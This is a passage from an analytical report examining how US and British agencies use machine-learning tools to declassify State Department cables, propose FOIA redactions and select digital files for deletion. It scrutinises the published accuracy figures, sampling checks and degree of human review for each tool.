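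In October 2023 Stein said that the model was 97 per cent as accurate as humans, Federal News Network reported. Read literally, this compares the model's accuracy rate with the reviewers' rate, which the department has not published. He probably meant that the model and the reviewers agreed on 97 per cent of decisions. He added that some of the other 3 per cent were faults in the data unrelated to review. The article did not mention that the software had left more than a third of the cables undecided, although the FOIA report and Altamirano Rayo had both said that people would have to review those cables.

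The number of cables has also changed in later accounts. *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*, published by the Partnership for Public Service, which ran Stein's course, credits his pilots with declassifying more than 78,000 cables. That is the size of the 1997 test set, which people had already reviewed and which included about 2,700 cables exempt from declassification.

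The first public release consisted of dozens of cables from late 1997, including a report of Madeleine Albright's meeting with Nelson Mandela. Stein presented it as the first such disclosure to use machine learning. But David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, had told the committee a month earlier that people had reviewed all of the 1997 cables. A trouble-free release would therefore be little evidence that the model is safe without human review.

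### Checks on the 1998 cables

If the model was wrong about 0.71 per cent of its releases in 1998, as in the 1997 test, then about 518 of the 72,891 cables it released should have stayed closed. This estimate assumes that the error rate stayed the same in a new year and that the test measured it correctly. The 1997 table confirms that 99.29 per cent of the model's releases were correct, but only as judged by past reviewers. They may have been wrong about some of the 346 releases counted as errors, and may have made other mistakes that the model also made. The department's slide on the 1998 results had question marks in place of the error rates, because nobody had reviewed the whole year by hand.

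Stehle and colleagues later published the results of two rounds of checks on the 1998 cables. Before retraining, reviewers read all 1,427 exemptions and a random sample of the releases. After retraining, they read 405 exemptions and a new sample of releases.

| Cables checked | Number | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, before retraining | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
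| Exemptions, before retraining | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Releases, after retraining | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Exemptions, after retraining | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

The 99.9 per cent figure means that reviewers objected to one or two of the 1,587 releases. At the 1997 error rate, they would have objected to about 11, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. One possible reason is that about 2 per cent of cables were exempt in 1998, compared with 3.5 per cent in 1997.

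The reviewers also probably knew the model's predictions. The department loaded them into its review software, and Charlston describes reviewers as "confirming" the results. In the 1997 test, people had made their decisions without seeing predictions. The lower rate of disagreement in 1998 is what one would expect if reviewers tended to accept the model's predictions, but it does not prove that they did.

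After retraining, the model marked 91 per cent of cables for release and left 8 per cent undecided. The poster attributes most of this change to retraining, although a caption also credits manual review of the undecided cables. Reviewers objected to 10 or 11 of the 2,037 releases they sampled. This was a higher rate than before, probably because the larger set of releases included cables that had been difficult for the model to classify in the first run.

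The department accepted the model's decision on 80 per cent of the 1998 cables, or about 97,000. At the rate found in the sample, about 500 of them should have stayed closed, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 250 to 900. The estimate of 500 is close to the 518 projected from the 1997 test, but this is partly a coincidence, because the error rate was lower and there were more cables.

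Agreement fell to 58.1 per cent for the exemptions, with reviewers disagreeing with about 170 of the 405. Stehle and colleagues attribute this to reviewers misinterpreting the declassification guidance, and report that reinforcing the policy solved the problem. This implies that the reviewers wanted to open cables that the guidance would have kept closed. If they misread the guidance in the same way when checking the model's releases, they would have approved some that they should have stopped, and the 99.5 per cent would be too high. The poster gives no agreement figure for either group after the correction.

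Stehle and colleagues report a final accuracy of 99 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point. Releasing every 1998 cable unread would have scored 98 per cent, the bottom of that range.

### Drift from one year to the next

Drift can come from changes in the cables or in the concerns of the reviewers who read them 25 years later. Cables from 1998 dealt with events that cables from 1995 and 1996 could not have covered, such as the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and the bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. Reviewers in 2023 also had different concerns from reviewers in 2020. Stein warned the FOIA Advisory Committee against assuming that everything about a country can be released just because reviewers released similar material before. A sudden event can make an old subject sensitive again, and the model would keep marking cables on that subject for release until someone retrained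 it.

Moving from 1997 cables to 1998 cables caused little visible drift in the model's performance. The share of cables that it could decide fell from 64 to 61 per cent, and agreement in the first check was higher than expected. But this was an easy test, because neighbouring years have much in common. Cables from late 2001, which come up for review in 2026, are likely to be much harder for a model that has learned mainly from the 1990s.

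Random checks may also miss drift in a narrow subject. Suppose a new subject accounts for 50 of the roughly 110,000 cables the retrained model marked for release, and the model is wrong about all 50. A random sample of 2,037 cables would contain about one of the 50 on average, and would have a 40 per cent chance of containing none. If the sample did contain one, it would look like an isolated mistake unless a reviewer recognised the subject.

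The department mainly guards against topic drift by retraining the model each year on new human decisions. In 2023 it also planned to ask its Office of the Historian which world events mattered in the year under review, which could help reviewers search deliberately for new subjects. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (slides, June 2024) lists spotting "topic drift over time" among the tasks that people keep, and mentions that staff were designing a dashboard to monitor the model. However, reviewers can notice drift only in the cables they read, and they no longer read most of them.

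Applying the model to other kinds of record is a bigger change than applying it to another year of cables. Stein expected it to start failing on an email with two or three different attachments, because the team had built it for cables. He later said that the technology handled PDFs, photographs and video poorly. By mid-2024 the department was adapting the model to electronic files such as memos, but had not published test results for them. Email is the larger problem because of its volume. Altamirano Rayo expects the number of classified emails to double every two years and to reach 12 million for 2018 alone.

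### Cables that contain other agencies' information

Charlston reports that another agency's classified information confused the algorithm. The difficulty starts with the model's task, which is to predict whether the State Department itself needs to protect a cable. The department may have no objection to releasing a cable that quotes a CIA report, but it still has to refer the cable to the CIA. A correct "declassify" prediction therefore means only that the department itself does not need to protect the cable. The poster describes 98 per cent of the 1998 cables as declassified with respect to the department's own interests.

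Stein told the FOIA Advisory Committee that the model was not very successful at identifying cables for referral, which he attributed to the small number of examples. A few thousand past referrals, divided among many agencies, may leave only a handful of examples for some agencies. He also saw a risk that a model reviewing email would learn to refer any message with another agency's address on it, and so refer a great many messages unnecessarily.

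Charlston hoped that the model would in time make referrals more accurate. The State Department was still improving a separate model for referrals in June 2024. It has published agreement rates for releases and exemptions but none for referrals. This gap is serious because disputes over other agencies' information accounted for about 60 per cent of the withdrawals in ISOO's 2006 audit. A cable could count as a correct release in all of the department's checks and still expose another agency's secret if nobody referred it to that agency.

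### Whether the model or the reviewers made the mistakes

The department also claims that the model has exposed mistakes by its reviewers. Kirby told the FOIA Advisory Committee that the team went back to reviewers with the 1997 cables on which their decisions had differed from the model's. In many cases, he said, the reviewers now agreed with the model's decision. He suggested that a 2 per cent error rate for the model might be lower than the human rate.

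The reviewers' change of mind is good evidence that some of the original decisions were wrong or at least doubtful. It does not establish a human error rate, because Kirby did not say how many decisions the reviewers reversed, and the reviewers knew what the model had recommended. The team also re-examined only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the model had learned from the reviewers. There were at most 510 disagreements, compared with 49,080 cables on which the model and the reviewers agreed. If both were wrong about 1 per cent of those cables, the team would have missed about 490 mistakes.

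Kirby's comparison also treats all errors alike. A reviewer who released every one of the 1997 cables would have an error rate of only 3.5 per cent, but would not be nearly as good as a model with an error rate of 2 per cent.

The 58.1 per cent result from 1998 is the clearest evidence of human inconsistency, because the department traced it to reviewers misreading the guidance. Staff discovered the problem after noticing the unexpected figure, and ordinary quality control might not have revealed it. The result also shows how closely the model's measured accuracy depends on the people who check it. The figure initially made the model look much worse, but the department then decided that the reviewers were at fault.

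Stein acknowledged that the project had assumed the decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996 were perfect, "which is of course a risk". He said it was sometimes humbling when the data scientists asked why reviewers worked as they did, because the only answer was that they had always done it that way.

### What people still decide

In October 2023 Charlston wrote that people confirmed the model's results and kept the final judgment, which could suggest that someone approved each cable. The department was more explicit in its FOIA report for that year, which said that the cables with confident decisions needed "only minimal human quality control".

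The State Department slides of June 2024 list four tasks for people: labelling training records where necessary, carrying out quality-control checks, reviewing cables the model cannot classify confidently, and watching for new topics. The list does not include approving each release. For 1998, reviewers read every cable the model marked for withholding, every cable it left undecided and a random sample of the rest. A person therefore made or confirmed every decision to withhold, but nobody at the department read most of the released cables as part of this review.

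Stein said the department also planned a final check, before putting cables online, for personal details and information protected by particular statutes. Kirby noted that reviewers could open any cable in any of the three groups. Neither measure amounts to a second declassification review of each cable.

By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the slides, though this is not the number released. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) repeats the figure. Neither source breaks it down by year. Two years of live review at the 1998 volume would come to about 240,000 cables, so the total may include cables that the model processed in training and testing, which people had already reviewed.

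The claimed savings also vary. Charlston reported that labour fell by over 60 per cent, counting the data scientists' time. The June 2024 slides give an 80 per cent cut in the volume that people review. Stehle and colleagues go further, claiming that the 1998 review saved over 80 per cent of reviewers' time. That would be true only if the remaining cables, which were the hardest for the model, took no longer to read than the others. Developing and training the model cost about $400,000, and the annual review now takes 20 weeks.

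The department has not delegated redaction to the software. In 2023 Stein said existing tools worked well on names, email accounts and some other private details but could not yet apply FOIA's exemptions. The National Security Archive's *National Archives Sunshine Week Panel Focuses on Artificial Intelligence and Government Access* (2024) describes the system the department built for FOIA staff, which matches new requests with earlier ones and with documents already released. A mistake by that tool could lead staff to search needlessly or miss a document, but it would not by itself disclose a secret.

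### Questions from outside the department

Jason Baron, the FOIA scholar whose tests on White House files appear above, made the most direct challenge at the committee's meeting. He supported the programme but asked what would happen when it made a damaging mistake. A system that is 98 per cent accurate makes 20,000 errors in a million documents, he said, and one of them might end up in the *Washington Post*. Stein replied that people make mistakes too and that the department had put controls in place. He asked whether the department should release nothing, and admitted that he did not have a great answer.

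Baron's figure overstates the number of wrongful releases because it also counts cables withheld unnecessarily and assumes that the software decides everything. In the 1997 test, the model marked 346 exempt cables for release out of 78,023, or about 4,400 per million. The department expects 650,000 cables a year by 2030. At the error rates found for 1997 and 1998, between 2,500 and 2,900 of them would be wrongly released.

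Cables left unreviewed at the deadline are generally declassified automatically, so releasing nothing is not a realistic alternative, contrary to what Stein's reply suggested. If 2 to 3.5 per cent of 650,000 cables were exempt, reviewing none of them by the deadline could expose 13,000 to 23,000 exempt cables. This is a stronger argument for the programme than its agreement with past reviewers, but it supports some kind of fast review and does not show that the present thresholds are right.

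Requesters and historians were more worried about wrongful withholding. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (June 2023) asked whether the model had learned from agencies' first decisions or from decisions corrected on appeal. It pointed out that agencies release more information in about a third of FOIA appeals, and that the interagency appeals panel overrules them 70 per cent of the time. Lauren Harper, who then represented the organisation on the committee, asked Stein a similar question about the FOIA pilot. He said the department had not yet used contested decisions and called doing so a great idea.

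The cable model was trained on reviewers' ordinary decisions, so it could have learned any tendency they had to keep too much classified. Appeal decisions would be a useful test for this, but they are too few and too unusual to replace the ordinary decisions as training data. The department could also ask reviewers to relabel older cables whenever a panel ruling affects them.

Another committee member, the historian Luke Nichter, had trained software to transcribe White House tapes and knew that vocabulary changes between administrations. He asked what had surprised the team. Stein mainly talked about being patient with the poor early results and asking whether material that reviewers treated as sensitive after 25 years really was.

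Historians also need to know what is missing from a release. The Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024) contains the minutes of a meeting between the department and its outside historical advisers. David Langbart of the National Archives asked what notices would mark withheld cables from the years after 1997. Timothy Kootz, by then the deputy assistant secretary, replied that AI tools had helped the department better understand what it had exempted or referred, and that about 3 per cent of cables fell into those groups. The minutes record no answer about the notices. Without such notices, a researcher cannot tell that a cable is missing and may not know to request it.

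The department's last detailed public account of the programme appears to come from that meeting. Kootz's office had just completed its first reorganisation in over 50 years, and the advisers expected to hear more in 2025. The State Department (2024) had scheduled four meetings for them that year, with closed sessions on declassification. In August 2025 it cancelled the September and December meetings and was undecided about holding one in March 2026, according to PRIA's summary of the official notice, *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

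The cancellations took away historians' regular opportunities to question the officials who run the model, as the cables from 2000 and 2001 were coming up for review. They are not evidence that the department stopped using or changed the model. The department appears to have published no agreement rates for any year after 1998.

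## What other US agencies report about their pilots

Other US agencies have released much less than the State Department, which published enough about its cable programme for outsiders to check some of its claims. Of these agencies, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the most figures, in a fact sheet on software that proposes redactions for FOIA requests. HHS described the pilot when it launched a new public records website on 24 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

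### The health department's redaction pilot

The software covers most stages of a FOIA request. Staff can use it to search HHS record systems, and it then identifies duplicates, helps decide which records the requester asked for, and proposes redactions for privacy, trade secrets and other grounds, with a reason for each decision. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* presents this as a first level of review that leaves analysts more time for difficult judgements at the second. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

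HHS reports that in one test the software processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes. It applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. HHS also reports an error rate below 5 per cent for the records submitted for its review so far, but does not define an error. The table applies a rate of exactly 5 per cent to this test to show how much the number of errors depends on the definition.

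| What HHS might have counted | Total in the test | Errors at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong redactions | 148,813 | 7,441 |
| Pages with a mistake | 13,089 | 654 |
| Documents with a mistake | 1,102 | 55 |

With 7,441 wrong redactions, the average document would contain nearly seven, and few might be free of mistakes. If HHS instead counted documents, about 1,047 of the 1,102 would have no mistakes.

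The definition also determines which mistakes the rate measures. If the rate is the share of the software's redactions that were wrong, it leaves out passages that the software failed to redact. HHS separately reports that the software left no name, personal address or identifying number unredacted "in the pages manually reviewed".

HHS does not give the number of those pages or explain how staff chose them. If they read 100 pages at random and found no missed identifier, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for misses on up to about 390 of the 13,089 pages. A random sample of 1,000 pages with no missed identifier would lower that limit to about 39. If staff chose the pages some other way, for example by taking the first few documents, the rule would not apply.

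Names, addresses and identifying numbers are also relatively easy for software to find. HHS makes no similar claim about trade secrets or commercial information, which are harder to recognise because a reviewer may need to know what a company's competitors already know. It also does not report how many redactions were unnecessary, and heavy over-redaction would also leave few names exposed. An average of 11 redactions a page could be excessive, unless the files are full of patients' details.

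An error rate below 5 per cent would be surprisingly low for exemptions that require judgement. The two FOIA lawyers who labelled the same White House paragraphs disagreed on 17 per cent of them. The HHS records may have contained mostly personal details, on which people agree more easily. Or the checkers may have seen the software's proposals before making up their own minds.

HHS says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion, but they could do this without reading every page. The phrase "in the pages manually reviewed" suggests that they did not read every page in this test. Analysts could not have found a missed name on pages where they looked only at the proposed redactions.

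Checking every page would take far longer than the software's eight hours. HHS does not publish a reading speed, but at an assumed one minute a page, one analyst would need 218 hours, or 27 eight-hour days, to check 13,089 pages. That pace would allow only about five seconds for each redaction and no time to look for missing ones. At two minutes a page, the work would take 436 hours.

In a larger test, the software processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes. If it ran day and night at that speed, HHS would need about 116 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours a day, to check all its output. In its 2026 annual FOIA report, HHS counted 302 full-time FOIA staff, 10 per cent fewer than in fiscal 2024, and they have other work to do. Full checking might still save time, because analysts would not have to mark 11 redactions a page themselves. But HHS compares the software's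 processing time with the many days manual review would have taken, and leaves out the time people spend checking the output.

The software's speed also depends on the material. It reviewed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in 2 minutes and 29 seconds. Another job, with 13 times as many cells, took "a few days", when at the same rate it would have taken about half an hour. HHS mentions that some cells contained narratives of more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference.

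Elsewhere in the annual report, HHS described the pilot as a test of whether a language model could find relevant records and identify exemptions. It expected faster responses and a smaller backlog "if successful", but did not define success. The November fact sheet doesn't either, so the 5 per cent figure cannot be compared with a target set in advance.

Another HHS tool could affect more requests. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes, received 33,003 of the department's roughly 55,000 requests in fiscal 2025. It is building software for the three exemptions that protect commercial information, personal privacy, and privacy in law-enforcement records. Analysts were due to start trying it in early fiscal 2026. HHS gave no accuracy results for the tool in its annual report.

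### Redaction and search tools at other agencies

Most of what is known about other agencies' tools comes from the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that drew on such inventories. The table combines the investigation's findings with other official and press accounts.

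| Agency | Software | Task | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Google AI tools | Recommend redactions | Planned for use by the end of September 2026 |
| Customs and Border Protection | RelativityOne | Tag documents as relevant to a request or not | In use |
| Interior Department | Microsoft tools | Redact possible attorney-client information | In use |
| Justice Department | aiWARE | Redact video | In use |
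| National Institutes of Health | Licensed video software | Track and redact faces | Licensed |
| National Archives | Amazon and Google tools under comparison | Find and redact personal details in digitised records | Pilot |
| National Archives | Not yet specified | Find and redact records for FOIA requests | Planned |

None of these agencies appears to have published accuracy results for the tool listed.

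The border agency's plan for the Google tools is the largest, covering 100,000 to 140,000 requests. Its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), received more than a million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025. Employees would review the recommendations to ensure that requesters receive "accurate and complete" information. According to the description, processing times would be much shorter, but Engadget gives the volume in requests, not pages, so it is hard to estimate how much employees would have to read.

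FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* quotes an inventory entry that may describe the same tool. DHS listed the tool as not yet deployed and not "high-impact", a category that requires stricter risk controls. DHS had 245,572 FOIA requests pending at the end of fiscal 2025, about 24,500 more than a year earlier. Nearly 100 of its government information specialists, the job category for FOIA staff, have left since January 2025. The backlog and departures give the department a strong reason to automate, but the departures also leave fewer experienced people to catch the software's mistakes.

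The border agency's other tool, RelativityOne, affects which records a requester receives. According to a 2024 DHS privacy document quoted by FedScoop, the platform "learns" from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. If it wrongly tags a whole record as irrelevant, the requester may never learn that the record exists, whereas a redaction is visible and can be appealed. Staff could check for such mistakes by sampling the documents tagged irrelevant, but the DHS inventory does not describe any checks.

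The inventory describes RelativityOne as a knowledge retrieval system. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that this description omits the ability most likely to call for closer scrutiny. The description may be brief because of the reporting rules. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report commercial products in consolidated form because listing each one separately would be impracticable. Outsiders who rely on the inventories will therefore learn least about ready-made products, which are the easiest for agencies to adopt.

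Agencies can also leave out sensitive uses. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) states that the requirement covers only unclassified, non-sensitive uses. The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some law enforcement-sensitive information from its inventory.

The published entries aren't always reliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors on cybersecurity tools, found that DHS did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly. DHS later changed some of the risk labels in its 2025 inventory. FedScoop reported that the border agency lowered the label for one identity-checking app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk-management answers it had already given. Anyone tracking a tool over time therefore needs to keep copies of its earlier entries.

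The Interior Department's tool performs a task that requires legal judgement. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, so copying a lawyer into a routine email does not make it privileged. Software that learned to associate lawyers' names with privilege would recommend withholding many ordinary messages.

For video, even a very low error rate can be too high. A ten-minute recording at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames. If a witness is on screen throughout and the software covers the face in 99.9 per cent of frames, the face remains visible in 18, and a viewer can pause the video on any of these to see it. The software at the National Institutes of Health lets staff review six videos at once, which saves time but could make such brief lapses harder to notice.

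The US National Archives (NARA) is comparing two tools for finding personal details in digitised records: a custom model built with Amazon's tools and a standard Google service. It will choose between them based on the test results. The comparison can show which tool does better on the same records, but even the better one may miss too many personal details.

NARA also plans a pilot that would find and redact records for FOIA requests. MuckRock, a news site that helps people file such requests, found a similar plan in an earlier NARA inventory and reported that budget constraints had hampered the agency's work on AI tools. In February 2026, NARA still listed the pilot as a future project with no start date, but it states that the project "will increase processing speed and accuracy". Inventory entries often describe what an agency hopes a tool will do, which readers could easily mistake for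 results.

More agencies are likely to buy such tools. Nearly 40 vendors took part in a government showcase of FOIA technology in 2026, and almost 85 per cent promoted AI features, according to FedScoop. DHS has since announced that it intends to award Deloitte a contract for customised FOIA software with AI tools.

### Defence and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon has paid for a study of declassification run by the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland. In June 2024, J. D. Smith, who leads a Pentagon records and declassification division, told the Public Interest Declassification Board that the study had validated a proof of concept, Federal News Network reported. He said the researchers had made a breakthrough by linking review rules to models that take account of context. His example was the word "kiloton", which could refer to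 grain in an Agriculture Department document and to a nuclear weapon in a Pentagon one.

Software has to make this distinction before it can review such a record, but deciding whether to release the record is harder. After the software recognises that a paragraph concerns a nuclear weapon, somebody still has to decide whether the information remains secret and which agency has authority over it.

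Smith expected the study to produce a "playbook" for other agencies and a request for proposals from industry. ARLIS was also working on the costs and design of a complete system. In May 2025, almost a year later, it was still testing models on real data to see which were suitable, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board. It also hoped to use the models for FOIA requests and for reviewing manuscripts by current and former officials before publication.

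Tests on the agencies' own records could overcome a major weakness of the public experiments. But neither Smith's reported remarks nor the board's account includes an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "proof of concept" handled a few chosen examples or a representative set of records.

Even less is public about the CIA's work. In July 2025 the agency showed the board several tools that it uses to speed up and improve parts of its declassification and release work. The board did not name the tools or publish any accuracy figures. Its term for the subject, "declassification automation", could mean anything from keyword searches to language models. A demonstration shows that software can work on examples its owner has prepared. To judge the tools' reliability, the board would need results from records that the CIA had not selected for their outcome.

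The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, described a more limited project to the board in May 2025. It has tagged the contents of its classification guide and put them in a searchable online portal for employees. Employees use the portal to find the relevant rule, then make the decision themselves. Review software could also use the portal, as Gelbard and Hamilton suggested for official guides in general.

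### How many agencies use AI for FOIA requests

About 19 per cent of agencies reported using AI for FOIA work in a National Archives survey of agency records officers, conducted between 13 January and 14 March 2025. *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025), from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), reports that 50 of the 269 respondents subject to FOIA answered yes, 209 answered no and 10 did not know. OGIS (2025) announced the results that September.

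OGIS describes the 19 per cent as agencies that use AI or machine learning "in FOIA processing", but the survey question covered only the use of such software to index, catalogue or organise records so that staff could find the ones a requester wanted. An agency that used AI only for redaction should have answered no, so the survey cannot show how many agencies let software propose redactions.

The survey may not measure search tools well either. Almost 74 per cent of respondents said they used e-discovery software, the kind developed for lawsuits, for FOIA requests or litigation. Some of this software, such as RelativityOne, can learn from reviewers' decisions, but a records officer who thought of it as an ordinary search tool might have answered no to the question about AI. The survey also gave every respondent equal weight, so an office with fewer than 15 employees counted as much as one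 that handles tens of thousands of requests.

OGIS adds that early adopters are showing that AI can identify sensitive information. The survey had no question about this, and OGIS's only example is the State Department's cable programme.

A newer survey does not update the 19 per cent figure. From January to March 2026, members of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed people who worked in FOIA offices or had left within the past three years. Of the 211 respondents, 193 were eligible. In the committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), participants say they would like AI to help with review and redaction. But most of the questions were open-ended and concerned burdensome requests, so the answers do not show how many offices already had such tools. The organisers recruited through a professional association and agency contacts, so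 the participants may not be typical of FOIA staff.

The committee's report helps explain why FOIA staff want faster review. The Department of Education lost 54 per cent of its FOIA staff, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs each lost 39 per cent. Backlogs across the government grew by 27 per cent in 2025. One participant reported taking leave to catch up on cases.

### What agencies have to disclose about errors

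In their yearly reports to the Attorney General, senior FOIA officials also answer a question about whether their agency uses machine learning or similar tools for searches or redactions and, if possible, how much time and money the tools have saved. The question does not cover how often the tools make mistakes. In its 2026 answer, HHS described the benefits it hoped for from the redaction pilot but did not estimate savings or errors.

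These reports are reasonable evidence that a tool exists, of which office is responsible for it, and of roughly how far the work has progressed. They are weaker evidence that the tool works, even if every statement in them is true, because an agency can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If ten agencies tested similar software and only the two with good results published them, readers would see two successes and not the other eight results.

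HHS may already have the figures to answer many of the questions about its pilot. Its analysts must approve every suggestion, so the system could record each redaction they remove and each one they add. HHS could use the removals to estimate precision for each exemption and the additions to count the misses that analysts caught. To find what both the software and the analysts missed, HHS would also need a blind check of a random sample of finished pages.

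Some agencies may already have done such checks without publishing them. MuckRock has asked several agencies for their contracts with AI vendors and for any assessments or audits of the tools in their FOIA offices, according to its article *We asked federal agencies about their efforts to use AI in FOIA*.

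## British trials of selection and sensitivity review

In February 2024 Britain's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, issued a transparency record on a tool that helps archivists choose which old files to keep and which to destroy. The record, *Automated Digital Document Review*, explains how the tool works, how staff tested it and how many files they deleted with it. Outsiders are still requesting this kind of detail from American agencies. The department states that the tool is not for sensitivity review, so people must still check the kept files before the public can see them.

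### How the tool picks files for deletion

One of the Cabinet Office's old stores held more than 11 million files. In the department's *Conquering the Digital Heap* (2023), David Canning, its head of digital knowledge and information management, estimated that one person would need 59 years to read them. Hiring 59 people to do it in a year would have cost over £2 million. The review would still have been hasty, because each person would have had to read about 186,000 files, or one every half-minute of the working year.

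Archivists first looked for whole sections of the filing system to discard, then for file formats unlikely to hold anything useful. They sorted the rest with a weighted word list called the Lexicon. Some of its terms suggest that a record has historical value, and others that it is redundant, outdated or trivial.

The software gives each file a score for how likely it is to be worthless. A listed term counts for more if it appears often in the file, if the file is short, or if few other files contain it. Search engines usually base this last adjustment on the logarithm of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of files and *n* is the number containing the term. With natural logarithms, a word in every file has a weight of zero, and a word in one file per thousand has a weight of about 6.9. Staff read samples of files with different scores before setting the deletion threshold.

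The software's recommendation also depends on the file's format. Archivists had found that roughly 15 per cent or more of files in some formats, such as PDFs and images, were valuable, compared with 1 per cent or fewer in others, such as icons and database files. The software recommends deleting a file in the first group only if it finds no valuable terms and at least one term that suggests rubbish. It recommends deleting a file in the second group if it finds no valuable terms. For example, it would recommend deleting an email that contained "admin", "stuff" and "template" but no terms on the valuable list.

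If the software cannot read a file's contents, it relies on the file's name and folder path. The department's example is a PDF called "RE inv: August workshop", which the software would recommend deleting. It could also recommend deleting a scan of a minister's handwritten decision saved as "admin template".

The department considered training a classifier but had too few labelled files and too little expertise. A word list lets archivists trace each recommendation to particular terms and rules, but they have to adjust it for every new collection because a term that indicated value in 2005 may not in 2022.

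Archivists check the resulting list of deletions, and the departmental record officer, who is responsible for compliance with public records law, must approve it by email. The Cabinet Office therefore describes deletion as a human decision, although people approve the list as a whole without reading every file. The department approved the Lexicon on 30 June 2022 and permanently deleted 1,663,180 files on 22 July. At the department's estimate of 200,000 documents a year, one reviewer would have needed more than eight years to read them all.

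### Testing the claimed error rate

The Cabinet Office puts the human error rate at about 1 per cent and the tool's at below 0.6 per cent. It allows deletion only if fewer than 1 per cent of files are wrongly marked for destruction.

The 1 per cent figure for human reviewers has little published support. According to the same record, reviewers had worked only on paper and often did not record why they destroyed a file, so their error rate was unknown. The figure must therefore come from newer tests, but the department does not say who took part, what they read or how it decided which answers were right. It also acknowledges that manual review was sometimes subjective.

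The tool's figure comes from a random sample of files that people had labelled, but the department does not give the sample's size. Its rule of thumb is to check 10 per cent of a collection or, if that is too many, 1,000 files chosen at random. *AI Insights* gives other departments the same rule. If staff checked 1,000 files and found six errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, so the true rate could be above the department's limit. At the same error rate, staff would need to check about 2,500 files, and find 15 errors, for the upper end to fall just below 1 per cent.

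A sample of 1,000 files would not show that the tool was better than people either. Suppose reviewers made ten mistakes in 1,000 files and the software made six. Even if both were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

The number of valuable files lost also depends on which total the 0.6 per cent applies to. The table uses the 5.1 million files the department had reviewed by the time of the record.

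| What the error rate is a share of | Valuable files deleted at 0.6% | Valuable files deleted at the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,663,180 deleted files | 10,000 | 16,600 |
| All 5.1 million files reviewed | 30,600 | 51,000 |
| The valuable files, if they were 10% of the 5.1 million | 3,100 | 5,100 |

The text of the record does not make clear what the limit is a share of. In one place it refers to "files reviewed", which would imply a loss of about 30,600 files. But *AI Insights* calls the same kind of benchmark a measure of precision, which would make the limit a share of the deleted files and put the loss at about 10,000. The formula itself is in an image attached to the record.

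If the limit is a share of either the deleted or the reviewed files, it is also easy to meet where few files are valuable. In formats where at most 1 per cent of files are valuable, the software could delete every file and still meet the limit. Recall for valuable files would be a better test of whether the tool protects the historical record, but the department has not published that figure.

### What permanent deletion changes

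The Cabinet Office cannot recover a file after deletion, so nobody can appeal the decision. It keeps the titles, the search code and the list of terms, which can show why a file was deleted but not what it contained. The State Department could ask reviewers to reconsider the cables on which they and its model disagreed, but the Cabinet Office's archivists cannot re-examine deleted files. If they later find that a term caused errors, they can correct the Lexicon only for future collections. The Cabinet Office could reduce this problem by keeping a random sample of the files marked for deletion for a few years, subject to data protection law, and having archivists judge them without knowing the software's recommendation.

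Some loss was unavoidable, because departments have never kept everything. *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, reports that departments have typically chosen only 2 to 5 per cent of their paper records for the National Archives in London. It also cites a 2017 government review, which concluded that keeping all digital files would break data protection principles and cost too much to maintain. If the Cabinet Office's error rates are right and both are shares of deleted files, people deleting the same number of files would have destroyed about 16,600 valuable ones, compared with the tool's 10,000. This is a reasonable argument for the tool, but it depends on the human error rate, which is poorly documented.

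UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal* reports that Canning told a conference the tool was helping to halt the growth in the department's stored digital objects. The total rose from 305 million in 2018–19 to 634 million in 2021–22, an average of about 110 million a year, and then fell slightly to 630 million. The deletion of 1.7 million files cannot explain why the growth stopped.

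*AI for accountability*, an article from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says the system avoided £2.2 million in costs. That is roughly the cost of employing 59 reviewers for a year, so the department saved this money only if it would otherwise have paid for a full manual review. The article also describes the system as part of work on sensitivity review, a use the Cabinet Office excludes.

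The department expects to receive only 30,000 to 80,000 files a year once it has dealt with the old collections. One reviewer reading 200,000 documents a year could finish those in two to five months. One of the department's conditions for using the tool is that a collection be too large for manual review, and the annual intake may not be.

### The National Archives' test of selection tools

The National Archives in London tried the approach that the Cabinet Office had lacked the labels to use. It invited five suppliers to train their products on its own files, and its data scientists built a simple classifier for comparison. The products were Adlib Elevate, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Iron Mountain's InSight and RecordPoint's Records365, according to the National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government*.

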